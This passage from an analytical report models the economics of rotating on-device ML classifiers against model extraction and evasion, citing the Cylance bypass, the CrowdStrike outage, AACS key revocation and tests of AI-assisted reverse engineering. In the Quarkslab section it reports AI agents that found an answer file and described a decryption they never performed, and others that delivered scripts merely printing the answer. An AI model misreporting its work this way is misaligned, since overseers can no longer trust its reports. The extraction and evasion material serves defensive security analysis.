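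Some models took less than an hour to extract and others could take several. The team budgeted two hours per app, so the 82 apps took at most 164 hours if the team kept to that. Including time spent on failed attempts, that is about nine hours per recovered model, or roughly $900 at $100 an hour. This figure excludes the time spent building the tool, which belongs to E.

The study did not follow any app through an update, so it does not measure e, but its results suggest that e may be low. Of the 15 recovered models that the paper describes individually, 12 were extracted with the tool's default method, even though they belonged to different apps and did different jobs. An attacker returning to an app they had already broken should have an easier time, since they would have an account and know when the app loads its model. Two hours of work would cost $200, which is within the $500 assumed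 for e in the running example. But Sun and colleagues only copied the models, and a break also requires making evasion attacks.

More than 81% of the apps had models that an attacker could use as they stood, mostly because the models took ordinary images or video as input. One exception was a malware detector whose developer had left the model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features it used. Sun and colleagues also recovered the list, but they don't say how long it took.

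Many developers license models from the same suppliers, so the 18 models appeared in 347 apps. One model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, was in 81 apps. An attacker can therefore spread the cost of one break over many targets. The supplier can also spread R over many customers, but the old attack keeps working on each app's users until that app's developer ships the new version.

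The study also estimates that a thief could save $772,040 by stealing a model instead of developing one. Most of this is a year's pay for five engineers. The figure isn't an estimate of R, because a maker doesn't repeat a year of development for each version. But the saving explains why a rival company might extract a model even if it has no interest in evading it.

### Whether old tools keep working

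Nayan and colleagues ran the same tools on newer apps. They obtained 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct, from about 210,000 app packages dating from 2020 onwards. They could take 48.8% of all the models, and 33.8% of the distinct ones, without decrypting anything. Evidently, few developers had started encrypting their models in response to publicity about the problem.

However, Nayan and colleagues recovered none of the ten encrypted models they picked in complete, usable form. Some apps required an account or would not run with the tool attached, and the tool had trouble locating the start and end of a model in memory. The researchers expect the tool to perform worse as developers adopt new model formats.

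The ten failed attempts are weak evidence that the tool had stopped working within a few years. Sun and colleagues had succeeded with only 18 of 82 apps (22%), and at that rate ten attempts would all fail about 8% of the time even if nothing had changed. The ten attempts also used different apps, not new versions of the same ones.

Their attempts to reproduce published attacks and defences provide better evidence of ageing. They gave two graduate students in cybersecurity up to a week to get a project's code working. Projects more than five years old were the hardest. Common problems included missing components and incompatibility with current software or hardware.

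An attacker therefore has to spend something on upkeep even if the defender changes nothing. This cost depends on how much time has passed, not on how many versions the defender has shipped. With 260 days between versions, as in Chrome, upkeep could be a noticeable part of e. With weekly versions, very little would go out of date between one break and the next, so rotating faster may lower e.

### Cylance's antivirus model

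Cylance sold an antivirus product for business and home computers that relied mainly on a neural network to detect malware. In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that they had worked out how the model scored files and had found harmless content that could be added to almost any malicious file to make it pass. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that this worked on all of the ten most common malware programs and on most of a larger sample of 384. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) gives a rate of about 84% for the larger sample. Cylance's own tests gave 50%, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019).

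Cylance had obfuscated its code, making it harder to follow without changing what it does, and had encrypted the model. The researchers expected decrypting and analysing the model to take days or weeks, and feared that finding the most important features among thousands would take weeks or months. They found shortcuts for both tasks. Vice does not report how long the work took, so the case shows only that E can be much lower than a skilled attacker expects.

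Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July, and Cylance released a fix on 21 July. Cylance removed the features that were easiest to fake, added checks for tampering and changed the model so that a few features could no longer dominate the score. These changes went beyond ordinary retraining and should have made the harmless content the researchers had collected much less useful, but their knowledge of how to analyse the product should still have been useful. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to make similar attacks harder to find, but warned that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering".

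On 7 September, 48 days after the fix, Skylight Cyber reported that the original attack still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they had no way to check. Rotation protects only the devices that receive the new version, so attackers could still target home users without having to break anything a second time.

Cylance's chief scientist told Vice that the company retrained its models about every six months, and that customers needed to update only if they wanted the latest improvements. Infrequent updates were one of the product's selling points. If a new version arrived every six months and attackers needed a month to break it, a working attack would exist more than 80% of the time.

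The two sides disagreed about how hard the flaw would be to correct. The chief scientist expected retraining to be quick. Skylight Cyber's chief executive pointed out that Cylance had made the model favour certain programs to prevent false alarms, so removing that bias might bring the false alarms back. The three-day fix suggests that Cylance could move quickly in an emergency, but it doesn't show how the fix affected false alarms or whether the company could have repeated the work every week.

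### Which protections the attacker pays for again

Encryption takes the defender almost no time. On a Pixel 6 phone, Nayan and colleagues encrypted a one-megabyte model in 0.05 seconds and decrypted it in 0.02. It also adds little work for an attacker who copies the decrypted model from memory. Sun and colleagues recovered the models from a loan app that had encrypted each one, bundled them together and encrypted the bundle again. Extra layers of encryption or a new key therefore add little to e.

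Some makers could also tie the model to the app. Nayan and colleagues describe a tool that adds an input to the model for a secret value, which the app supplies. Without that value, a copied model gives wrong answers. The maker can change the value with every release, so the attacker has to find it again. But the app must contain the value or be able to compute it, so an attacker who has found it once knows where to look.

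Obfuscation has more potential to make attackers repeat their work, because software can apply it automatically and differently for each release. How much they must redo depends on their tools. A tool that relies on certain code being in a fixed place will probably fail after the code is rearranged, but one that waits for a readable model to appear in memory may not need any changes. Makers can target the second kind of tool with runtime checks that detect when someone is observing the program and make it misbehave, and they can vary those checks too. *Deobfuscation in the Age of Agentic Reverse Engineering* (Altamura, 2026) includes this kind of diversification among possible defences against automated attackers.

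Suppose such changes added four hours of work to every break in the running example. At $100 an hour, e would rise from $500 to $900. The longest rotation period that deters the attacker would rise from 4.5 days to 6.5, even if the break delay stayed the same. Deterrence would then cost about $7,700 a day, down from $11,100 and below the $10,000 a day that the attack costs. But the maker would have to find protections that add four hours every time, and the studies of apps don't measure this.

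*The Defensive Stack Is Exposed*, an essay by the security consultancy TrustedSec, warns companies against relying on obfuscation and secret formats, which it says offer only "temporary friction". A defender who rotates the model is in a better position, because the friction only has to last until the next release, as long as that release adds new friction.

Secure hardware adds most to E, because a trusted execution environment prevents the attacker from accessing the readable copy of the model. Attackers can try to infer the model from indirect signs such as memory-use patterns, but this is difficult in practice. Nayan and colleagues tried two published attacks of this type on models from real apps. One could not process the data from those models, and the other supported only four types of outdated hardware.

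An attacker who found a flaw in the hardware could probably use it on every later version until the phone's manufacturer fixed it. E would then be very high, but e could still be low. Without such a flaw, the attacker can send inputs to the protected model on their own phone and train an imitation on its answers. The attacker has to repeat this for each version, but it need not take long. Nayan and colleagues mention 10,000 queries as an example of an optimised attack. At 0.4 seconds per page, the speed that Saha Roy and Nilizadeh reported for their phishing detector, that many queries would take a little over an hour. The imitation would not be exact, so some evasion attacks that fool it would fail against the original.

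Secure hardware also creates recurring work for the defender. Nayan and colleagues set up ShadowNet, which runs the sensitive parts of a model in a trusted execution environment and the rest on the phone's graphics processor. They describe the manual effort as "huge", which included splitting the model and generating separate parameters for the protected part. A maker would have to repeat at least some of this work for every new version. Leaving out the graphics processor would be simpler but slower, and Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the apps with models in their study used one.

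### What AI systems can do for the attacker

Most of the effort in extraction is reverse engineering, or working out how a program operates from its shipped version. In the estimate for Chrome, labour accounted for about $460 of the $500 cost of a later break. An AI system that could do the same work unattended might therefore cut e to a small fraction of $500.

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026) describes a test of this kind from April 2026. Engineers wrote a small program that checks a password and used an academic tool, Tigress, to obfuscate it in different ways. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, to recover the password by analysing each version without running it. The model had standard reverse-engineering software and no human help. Another copy of the model supervised the attempts and stopped those that seemed to be making no progress.

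| Obfuscation | Programs tested | Solved | Cost of each solved program | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | $0.43 | 2 minutes |
| One method | 6 | 4 | $0.47 to $6.00 | 2 to 25 minutes |
| Two methods | 6 | 3 | $1.08 to $3.85 | 6 to 19 minutes |
| Heavier combinations | 7 | 0 | – | – |

The model solved eight of the 20 programs. Elastic Security Labs reports an average cost of $2.39 per success, although the individual costs it lists average about $2.03. Including failed attempts, the cost was roughly $9 per success, which would pay for a few minutes of a human specialist's time.

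The engineers then applied the same methods at their most aggressive settings to six of the seven obfuscated programs that the model had solved. The model solved all six again. In the worst case, its cost rose from $1.47 to $6.60 and its time from eight minutes to 35. Combining several methods, however, did stop the attack, at least within the budget.

These results probably understate what an attacker could do with a real app, because the model was not allowed to run the programs, while someone who owns a phone can run the app and watch what happens. The engineers used the same AI model to design new obfuscation, including a program with 100,000 layers of encryption. The layers are extremely slow to remove by reasoning about the program but quick to remove by running it, so they would be much less of an obstacle to an attacker with a phone.

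*Defeating AI-Assisted Reverse Engineering or at Least Trying To*, from Quarkslab, a French security company that develops software protection, reports a test closer to that situation. Quarkslab gave AI agents (models that can use tools and work through a task on their own) programs containing hidden text and asked them to recover it. The agents could run pieces of the code in an emulator, which imitates the processor the program was made for. They needed about 45 minutes on average to recover text from protected code.

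The agents found the parts of the program that decoded the text, reproduced them and ran them, without undoing the obfuscation or having to understand the rest of the program. This was true of every AI model Quarkslab tried, up to Opus 5, a later version than the one in Elastic Security Labs' test. It matters for classifiers because an app must contain whatever it needs to decrypt its own model, and an attacker who can run that code doesn't have to understand it.

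The 45-minute average warrants some caution. In one session, an agent found a file containing the answers and then described a decryption it had never performed. In others, agents delivered scripts that just printed the right answer. Quarkslab doesn't say how many such sessions the average includes. Quarkslab also has a commercial interest in concluding that obfuscation still raises the attacker's costs, although Elastic Security Labs reached the same conclusion.

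Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues tested three AI agents on 24 reverse-engineering puzzles from security competitions and found patterns in how they failed. The agents too readily trusted what they observed, stuck to plans that weren't working, ran out of room for information and fell back on what was familiar from training. Different kinds of protection exploited different weaknesses. A maker could use these weaknesses to design misleading clues, and Quarkslab saw agents waste effort on a suggestive file name. But newer AI models may not fall for the same clues, so the maker might have to keep inventing new ones.

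### Experts and newcomers

AI assistance helps some attackers more than others. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, 2026) compared 24 experts and 24 novices over 109 hours of reverse engineering. With a language model's help, the novices understood programs about twice as fast and reached the level of the experts, who barely improved. According to EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), an account of the same experiment, experts often pursued flaws that the AI had wrongly reported, which sometimes took them much longer than working without it.

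If this carries over to classifiers, AI assistance lowers E more than e. An established attacker already has the skills and scripts that a newcomer has to acquire, so assistance saves them less. But the experiment only tested people using AI as an assistant, and an agent that runs unattended overnight could also save an expert considerable time.

### From test programs to classifiers

None of these tests involved extracting a classifier, so they don't give values of E, e or d for one. A classifier should be easier to extract in some ways. The attacker only has to copy its parameters, not understand them, and can compare the copy's answers with the real app's. This check would catch most of the false successes that Quarkslab saw. But a commercial app is far larger than any of the test programs, and copying the model is only part of a break.

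*A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard measures of both the quality of an extracted model and the cost of extracting it. The most useful test for rotation would have the same agent extract the model from two successive versions of an app and record the cost of each extraction.

Automation could shorten the break delay even if it saved no money. An agent can start as soon as a version appears and work continuously, and an attacker can run several at once. Some steps would still take computing time, such as reworking each phishing page to get past Chrome's image network, but an attacker could divide that work among many processors.

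The table below shows how such changes would affect the running example. The reductions are assumed, a version still costs the defender $50,000, and the newcomer plans to attack for one year. The last two columns give the slowest rotation that deters each attacker and its daily cost to the defender.

| What automation changes | To deter an established attacker | To deter a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
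| Nothing | 4.5 days, $11,100 | 9.8 days, $5,100 |
| E falls from $40,000 to $4,000 | 4.5 days, $11,100 | 4.7 days, $10,600 |
| e falls from $500 to $50 | 2.25 days, $22,200 | 5.0 days, $10,100 |
| d falls from 2 days to half a day | 3 days, $16,700 | 6.5 days, $7,600 |
| All three | 0.75 days, $66,700 | 0.8 days, $63,100 |

Without automation, the defender in this example could afford to keep newcomers out, because $5,100 a day is about half of what an attack costs. A tenfold fall in E removes that advantage even if established attackers gain nothing. A shorter break delay does less damage by itself. With all three changes together, the defender would need a new version about every 18 hours to deter an established attacker, and that would be cheaper than the attack only if each version cost less than $7,500.

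## What a new version costs the defender

Whether a defender could cut the cost of a version to $7,500 depends on what the money is spent on. R has five parts: data and labels, computing time for training, validation, release, and the expected cost of a bad release (the chance that a version goes badly wrong, multiplied by the damage if it does). The table shows a possible breakdown of the $50,000 in the running example, for a small phishing filter on 100 million devices. Labour costs $100 an hour, as before, and all the amounts are assumptions.

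| Part of R | What the maker pays for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data and labels | 100 hours to review 18,000 new pages at 20 seconds each | $10,000 |
| Training compute | 100 hours on a rented graphics processor at $3 an hour | $300 |
| Validation | 200 hours of testing and checking doubtful verdicts | $20,000 |
| Release | 80 hours of engineering, plus delivery of a 1.7-megabyte file at one cent per gigabyte | $9,700 |
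| Expected cost of a bad release | A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 million | $10,000 |

Training is by far the cheapest part, and would still be if the processor cost $30 an hour. The estimate of 100 hours is also high for a very small classifier. Percival's nine minutes of training would cost 45 cents at $3 an hour. Cheap variants mainly save training time, so in this example they would cut R by less than 1% unless the maker also tested them less.

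### When the classifier is a language model

The proportions change for a language model that runs on the device, such as the one Chrome uses to spot tech support scams. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) in the training text. A model with three billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 1.8 × 10²² operations. A graphics processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take 12,500 hours and cost $37,500 at $3 an hour.

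A maker rarely has to repeat all of that, because it can keep the general model and train it further on examples of scams. Training on 100 million tokens of examples takes about 75 minutes and costs less than $4.

The cost of delivery is harder to avoid. The model takes up 1.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so sending it to 100 million devices at one cent per gigabyte costs $1.5 million, forty times as much as training it from scratch. The maker could instead send a 20-megabyte file of adjustments to the model already on the device, for $20,000. But most of the parameters would then stay the same between versions, which probably helps old attacks keep working.

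### Three million clean pages

Suppose the maker wants the filter to raise a false alarm on fewer than one clean page in a million. At a billion checks a day, even that limit allows up to 1,000 false alarms.

If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance that n independent clean pages all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The maker can be 95% confident that the rate is below p when this chance is no more than 5%, which requires

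n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

To support a claim that false alarms occur on at most one page in a million, the maker needs about three million pages with no false alarms. If one occurs, it needs about 4.7 million pages, and if two occur, it needs 6.3 million.

A model with half the permitted false-alarm rate has only a 22% chance of passing this test, which requires three million pages without a false alarm. To have a 95% chance, a model would need a rate of about one false alarm in 58 million pages. A maker whose models are only somewhat better than the limit therefore has to test on far more than three million pages or reject many acceptable models.

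Frequent releases raise the requirement further. A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If a maker tested 52 such models in a year, it would have a 93% chance of approving at least one. To reduce that chance to 5%, it would need about 6.9 million pages per version.

Running the test costs little. At the 0.4 seconds per page that Saha Roy and Nilizadeh reported for their detector, three million pages take about 333 hours of machine time, or $333 at $1 an hour, and the maker can spread the work over many machines. Finding suitable pages is much harder. Three million pages from 10,000 websites are not three million independent samples, because pages on the same site share code and design. A sample of real browsing also contains some phishing, so a person has to check whether each alarm is false. And once engineers have used a set of pages to correct the model's errors, passing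 a later test on the same pages is weak evidence of how the model will do on new ones. Faster processors and better training methods do not solve these problems with the pages.

*Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, 2010) describes a much looser test for Google's server-side phishing classifier. Google required at least 90% precision (the share of flagged pages that are phishing) and 90% recall (the share of phishing pages that the classifier flags). About 1% of the pages in its data were phishing, so 90% precision meant a false-alarm rate of around 0.1%. A maker can verify that rate with 3,000 clean pages instead of three million.

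The looser limit was workable because the server examined only links from spam and user reports. It also skipped 2,778 well-known sites, and a person reviewed any other popular page before Google blocked it. But a filter on the device checks every page the user opens. At a billion checks a day, a rate of 0.1% would produce a million false alarms.

### Errors that the old model did not make

Two models with the same error rate can make different errors. A negative flip is an input that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained the same image classifier twice on the same photographs. The two models got 30.24% and 30.29% of the test images wrong, yet 6.44% of the images were negative flips. About a fifth of the second model's errors were therefore new.

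A better model also makes new errors. When Yan and colleagues moved to a larger network, the error rate fell to 25.85%, but 4.89% of the images still flipped from right to wrong. In another test, the old model was trained on 500 classes of object and the new one on 1,000. On images from the original 500 classes, the flip rate was 8.05%. A maker who extends a phishing filter to a new kind of scam might see similar flips.

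Their main remedy was to penalise the new model during training when its outputs differed from the old model's, with a penalty six times as heavy on images the old model had classified correctly. This cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% but raised the overall error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks in each version cut negative flips to 1.70%, but a phone would have to run all 16. Researchers have since studied the problem in language models and image search, and work on remedies continued in 2025 with *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*.

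The first remedy reduces new errors by making the new model behave more like the old one, which is a problem for rotation because an attack on one model is more likely to work on the other when the two are similar. Yan and colleagues did not test attacks, so the size of this effect is unknown. Ideally, the new model would agree with the old one on ordinary inputs and disagree on attacked ones, but the maker would then have to test for both. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* treats attacked inputs that only the old model withstood as a separate kind of negative flip.

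The flip rate can't be higher than the new model's error rate, so a filter with very few false alarms has very few new ones. But rotation spreads false alarms over more people. If each version wrongly flags 500 websites, and a fifth of those were not flagged by the previous version, each release affects 100 more site owners. With weekly releases, that is about 5,100 additional sites in a year, and the maker has to deal with their owners' complaints even though the filter is no less accurate.

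### When a bad update reaches everyone

On 21 April 2010, McAfee released a routine update to its antivirus program's malware definitions. After the update, the program identified svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, as malicious on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, according to US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010). Affected computers crashed or kept restarting, as ITPro reported in *McAfee apologises as update cripples Windows XP PCs*. Early estimates of the number of affected machines started at 30,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs*.

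Companies that distributed updates centrally seem to have received the faulty file faster. They could not use the same system to undo the damage, because affected machines lost their network connection, as DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains.

McAfee's mistake was a false alarm about one file, which would hardly have changed the average false-alarm rate on a sample of three million files. To catch an error like this, an antivirus maker has to keep a list of files that the program must never flag and test them on every supported version of the operating system.

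CrowdStrike's outage on 19 July 2024 was much larger. The company sells Falcon, a security program for businesses. At 04:09 UTC it released an update that crashed Windows computers, and it withdrew the update 78 minutes later. By then the update had affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

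The update that caused the crash contained new rules for spotting suspicious behaviour, not a retrained model. CrowdStrike delivers such rules separately from the machine-learning models in Falcon. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the rules and the program that read them. The rule format had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never looked for a value there. When one of the new rules required a specific value in that field, the program tried to read past the end of its list and crashed.

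CrowdStrike had tested the format in March, and four earlier sets of rules had worked. Its 12 automated test cases all accepted anything in the 21st field, just as the earlier rules did. The software that checked new rules before release was built on the wrong assumption that the program would supply 21 values.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* breaks down these losses, with $1.94 billion for healthcare companies, $1.15 billion for financial companies and $0.86 billion for airlines. CIO Dive reported that another firm, CyberCube, put insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion. These are early estimates from models, and the $5.4 billion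 leaves out smaller companies and the rest of the world.

CrowdStrike's share price fell 32% in 11 days, erasing $25 billion in market value, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). A judge has dismissed claims by shareholders and airline passengers, though the passengers are appealing and the shareholders may amend their complaint. Delta Air Lines, which puts its loss at about $500 million, is still suing.

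Much of the damage fell on customers. A maker who includes users' losses in D also has to include them in R. Otherwise the maker counts the fraud that rotation prevents but not the outages it causes.

The expected cost is also very uncertain. If each release had one chance in 100,000 of causing a $5.4 billion loss, that risk would add $54,000 to R, more than the whole cost of a version in the running example. At one chance in a million, it would add $5,400. A maker can't learn from experience which figure is right. By the same arithmetic as for false alarms, a maker would need 30,000 releases without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance is below even one in 10,000, which would take 577 years at one release a week.

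A disaster with a phishing filter would usually be much smaller. A wrong verdict in a browser shows the user a warning page, whereas parts of Falcon run inside the core of Windows, where an error can stop the whole computer. Blocking a large bank's website for a day would still be expensive, but the filter's maker could reasonably use a lower figure than CrowdStrike's.

### Testing on some users first

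After the outage, CrowdStrike changed its build tools to check that the number of fields matches, and made the program check the length of its list before reading from it. It added automated tests that put a specific value in every field, and it now tests every new set of rules instead of relying on the test of the format. It sends new rules to a small group of machines first, then to larger and larger groups, and waits at each stage to look for problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install them.

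Other companies have had similar failures since. In November 2025, Cloudflare changed a configuration file for its bot-detection system. The file grew larger than expected, spread across the company's network and caused crashes that disrupted websites used by millions, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*.

A staged release reduces the loss from a bad version. If the maker sends the new version to 1% of devices first and spots the fault there, the loss could be about a hundredth as large. In the running example, the expected cost of a bad release would fall from $10,000 to about $100, which would lower R from $50,000 to $40,100.

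A staged release also gives the attacker a head start. The attacker can begin work as soon as one of their devices receives the new version, while most users still have the old version and remain vulnerable to the old attack. If the first group is a random 1% of devices, an attacker with 300 devices has a 95% chance of having at least one in it.

If the average device gets each version a day late, only one day of the two-day break delay protects it. To deter the attacker, the defender must then rotate at least every 3.5 days instead of every 4.5. Deterrence then costs about $11,500 a day even at the lower R, slightly more than the $11,100 it cost without a first stage. If the first stage lasts only an hour, deterrence costs about $9,000 a day, less than the $10,000 that the attack costs.

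An hour is probably enough to notice that computers are crashing, but measuring a low false-alarm rate takes longer. If all devices together make a billion checks a day, 1% of the devices take 7.2 hours to make three million, and someone still has to find out which alarms were false. A maker can avoid giving attackers a head start by testing on its own employees' machines, but those machines make fewer checks, and employees visit a narrower range of sites.

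### Retraining that happens anyway

Comparing the full R with the losses that rotation prevents can overstate what rotation costs. Many makers retrain even when nobody is attacking the model, because the inputs change as new scams appear, companies redesign their login pages and old phishing sites disappear. The cost of rotation should therefore include only the additional cost of releasing versions more often.

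Frequent training can take little human labor, as it did for Google's server-side classifier. Whittaker and colleagues trained a new model every day on about ten million pages from the previous three months. The labels came from Google's own published blacklist, and people reviewed less than 1% of the pages that entered the system.

Each daily run produced six models. The system trained five of them without the data from a different period of almost three weeks each, then tested each model on the pages left out. It trained the sixth on all the data and put it into use if the results met Google's targets. Google left out whole periods because a phishing campaign can consist of thousands of nearly identical pages. In one training set, a single campaign supplied about 51,000 of the 103,684 phishing pages. If the system had chosen test pages at random, it would have tested the models on near-copies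 of pages in their training data.

Google trained its phishing classifier daily to pick up new trends, but a model still detected more than 90% of phishing pages several weeks after training. This suggests that keeping up with ordinary changes required a new version only every few weeks. Chrome's on-device filter was a local version of the same classifier, as Liang and colleagues noted, but its rule-based model changed only about every 260 days between 2019 and 2023.

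Some of R also depends more on time than on the number of versions. If the maker of the filter in the running example already reviews new pages as they arrive, an extra version can use the same labels, which saves $10,000. At $40,000 per extra version, deterrence costs about $8,900 a day, less than the attack costs.

The net cost of deterrence also depends on how often the maker would release new versions anyway. In the running example, a maker who ships a $50,000 version every week pays about $14,300 a day, half for new versions and half in losses to the attacker. By releasing slightly more often than every 4.5 days, it could deter the attacker and reduce the total to about $11,100 a day. For a maker who would otherwise release monthly, the daily total is almost the same without deterrence ($11,000) as with it ($11,100).

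CrowdStrike's models are a more recent example of how retraining and release can differ in speed. The company updates them with new threat data but ships them only in full releases of its Falcon program. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes automated and manual tests, followed by use by its own staff, use by early adopters, and general release. An extra version of the model would have to go through all these stages.

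Customers can also choose to stay one or two releases behind. If releases came monthly, a customer two behind would run a model that attackers could have studied for two to three months. More frequent releases would help them only by shortening that time. CrowdStrike had a faster channel for its behaviour rules because full releases were too slow to keep up with changing threats, and the faulty update of July 2024 went through it.

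### What AI can save the defender

AI can reduce some of the defender's costs, as it does the attacker's. A language model that reads 2,000 tokens per page at $1 per million tokens could label the 18,000 pages in the example for $36, compared with $10,000 for human labellers. A maker that takes its labels from an existing blacklist, as Google did, would save less because it already avoids most of that labour.

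Automatic labels can also compound errors. Whittaker and colleagues worried that a model trained on a blacklist containing errors could learn to repeat them and add more to the list. To prevent this, they had people review users' phishing reports and complaints. A maker who relied on a language model for labels would need a similar check from outside the system.

AI could write more test cases and look into false alarms during testing. More tests would have helped CrowdStrike, since one test with a specific value in the 21st field should have exposed the fault, but a simple program could have generated that test without AI. Validation would still need the same number of clean pages, however capable the tools became.

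If AI cut all the labour in the running example by 90%, R would fall from $50,000 to $15,800, and the expected cost of a bad release would make up nearly two thirds of the new total. If the attacker had automated nothing, deterrence would cost only about $3,500 a day.

If the attacker had automated as well, reducing E, e and d as in the last section, the defender would have to release a version every 18 hours and pay about $21,100 a day. Even with no labour, a version would cost $12,000, above the $7,500 limit for that attacker. The defender would also have to reduce the risk of a bad release.

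A first stage of 7.2 hours on 1% of devices could do that, but it would use up more than half of the attacker's half-day break delay. The defender would then have to release a version about every 11 hours, and deterrence would pay only if each version cost less than about $4,500. Computing, delivery and the remaining risk come to $2,100. The other $2,400 would buy 24 hours of labour, compared with 380 hours in the original example, so the maker would have to automate about 94% of the work.

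## What a break earns and when the attacker uses it

All these limits on the cost of a version assume a single attacker who earns $200 a day. An attacker recovers the cost of a break in e/A days, and A, their daily earnings, depends on whether they keep the break, sell it or publish it for anyone to use.

### One break, many users

Suppose 50 phishers use the same break and each earns $200 a day. Together they earn $10,000 a day but need to pay e only once per version. That cuts e/A from 2.5 days to 500/10,000 = 0.05 days, or 72 minutes. To make the break unprofitable for the group, the defender must rotate at least every 2.05 days instead of every 4.5. Nearly all of that interval is the two-day break delay, so raising the attacker's costs barely helps. Adding $300 to e lets the defender wait only 43 minutes longer between versions, compared with 1.5 days longer against a single phisher.

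| Phishers sharing the break | Combined income per day | e/A | Slowest rotation that deters them | Daily cost of deterrence | Daily loss if each does $10,000 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | 2.5 days | 4.5 days | $11,100 | $10,000 |
| 5 | $1,000 | 0.5 days | 2.5 days | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 50 | $10,000 | 0.05 days | 2.05 days | $24,400 | $500,000 |

The last column shows why sharing can strengthen the case for rotation. If each phisher reaches new victims, the harm grows fiftyfold while the cost of deterrence about doubles. This assumes the break delay d stays at two days, but a market of that size could pay for more engineers and computers to shorten it. With 50 phishers, rotation would no longer be worthwhile if d fell below about 72 minutes.

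If the 50 buyers mostly compete for the same victims, neither their combined income nor the harm rises much, and the original figures roughly hold. The defender is worst off when income rises but harm doesn't, which can happen if the buyers are better than the original attacker at turning stolen passwords into money.

A seller also collects only part of what the buyers earn. If each of the 50 buyers pays a tenth of their income, the seller takes in $1,000 a day and needs half a day to recover e. A new version every 2.5 days would therefore make the business unprofitable. The seller could respond by raising the price.

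Someone who publishes a break may not be after money, in which case faster rotation won't deter them. It won't deter people who use the published break either, since they paid nothing for it. But publication lets the defender see the attack and test the next version against it.

### Revoking the keys to films

The best-documented contest of this kind is over AACS, the encryption on HD DVD and Blu-ray films. Each licensed player, whether hardware or software, contains secret device keys. The player uses them to decrypt the disc's header, which gives it a title key, and then uses the title key to decrypt the film. *AACS*, a series of blog posts from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that anyone who extracts the device keys can write a program that does everything the player does. The authority that runs AACS can then revoke those keys so that they no longer work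 on new discs.

Revocation resembles rotation because in both cases the defender replaces a secret that attackers have taken from a user's machine. Princeton CITP describes "economies of scale in key extraction." After taking title keys from a few discs, an engineer knows where the player stores them and may be able to automate the rest. The costs are therefore similar in structure to those of rotation, with a high E and a low e in the terms used for classifiers.

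In January 2007, the computer scientist Edward Felten modelled the contest for Princeton CITP's *AACS* series. In his model, studios release discs at a steady rate. Protection adds revenue to each disc at a rate that decays exponentially after release, with about 63% of the total earned in the first L days. The attacker compromises a new player every C days on average, at random times. The attacker can use a compromised player to wipe out the remaining value of protection on every disc already released, but doing so reveals which player it was, and the authority then revokes that player's keys for future discs.

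Felten found that the studios keep approximately this share of the value that protection adds:

C/(C + L).

The formula is easy to derive if the attacker uses each compromised player immediately. If the next compromise comes x days after a disc's release, the studio has already collected 1 − exp(−x/L) of the disc's value. Averaging over x, which is exponentially distributed with mean C, gives the studio an average share of C/(C + L).

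If a compromise takes 20 days (C) and a disc's value decays over 60 (L), the studios keep 20/80 = 25% of that value. If the numbers are reversed, they keep 75%. Felten had no good data on either, but he expected C to be weeks and L to be months. A commenter objected that no film in the current top ten of DVD sales had been there for more than five weeks, which suggested an L of two or three weeks. If C and L were both 20 days, the studios would keep half.

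The model has no equivalent of e or A. The attacker wants to do as much damage to the studios as possible, whether or not a compromise earns back its cost, so the authority cannot deter the attacker and can only try to be faster.

### Why an attacker might wait

In Felten's model, the attacker does best by waiting a certain time after the last revocation before using a newly compromised player. Just after a revocation, few discs with the new protection are out, so the attacker would unlock very few films and still lose the player's keys to revocation. Waiting gives the studios time to release more discs, although those already on sale lose some of their value while the attacker waits.

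The attacker gains little by waiting, and how quickly it can compromise players matters much more. In a simplified version of the model, the attacker starts looking for another player only after losing the previous one. With C = 20 and L = 60, the best wait is about 16 days, which lowers the studios' share from 25% to about 23%.

An attacker may also hold back to keep a threat in reserve. A different post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series describes a hypothetical attacker who keeps the device keys secret and releases title keys for a few films a week. If the authority revokes the device keys, the attacker has no more reason to hide them and can publish them, which would let others decrypt every older disc. The authority might therefore prefer to tolerate a slow leak, and the attacker would leak just slowly enough to avoid a revocation.

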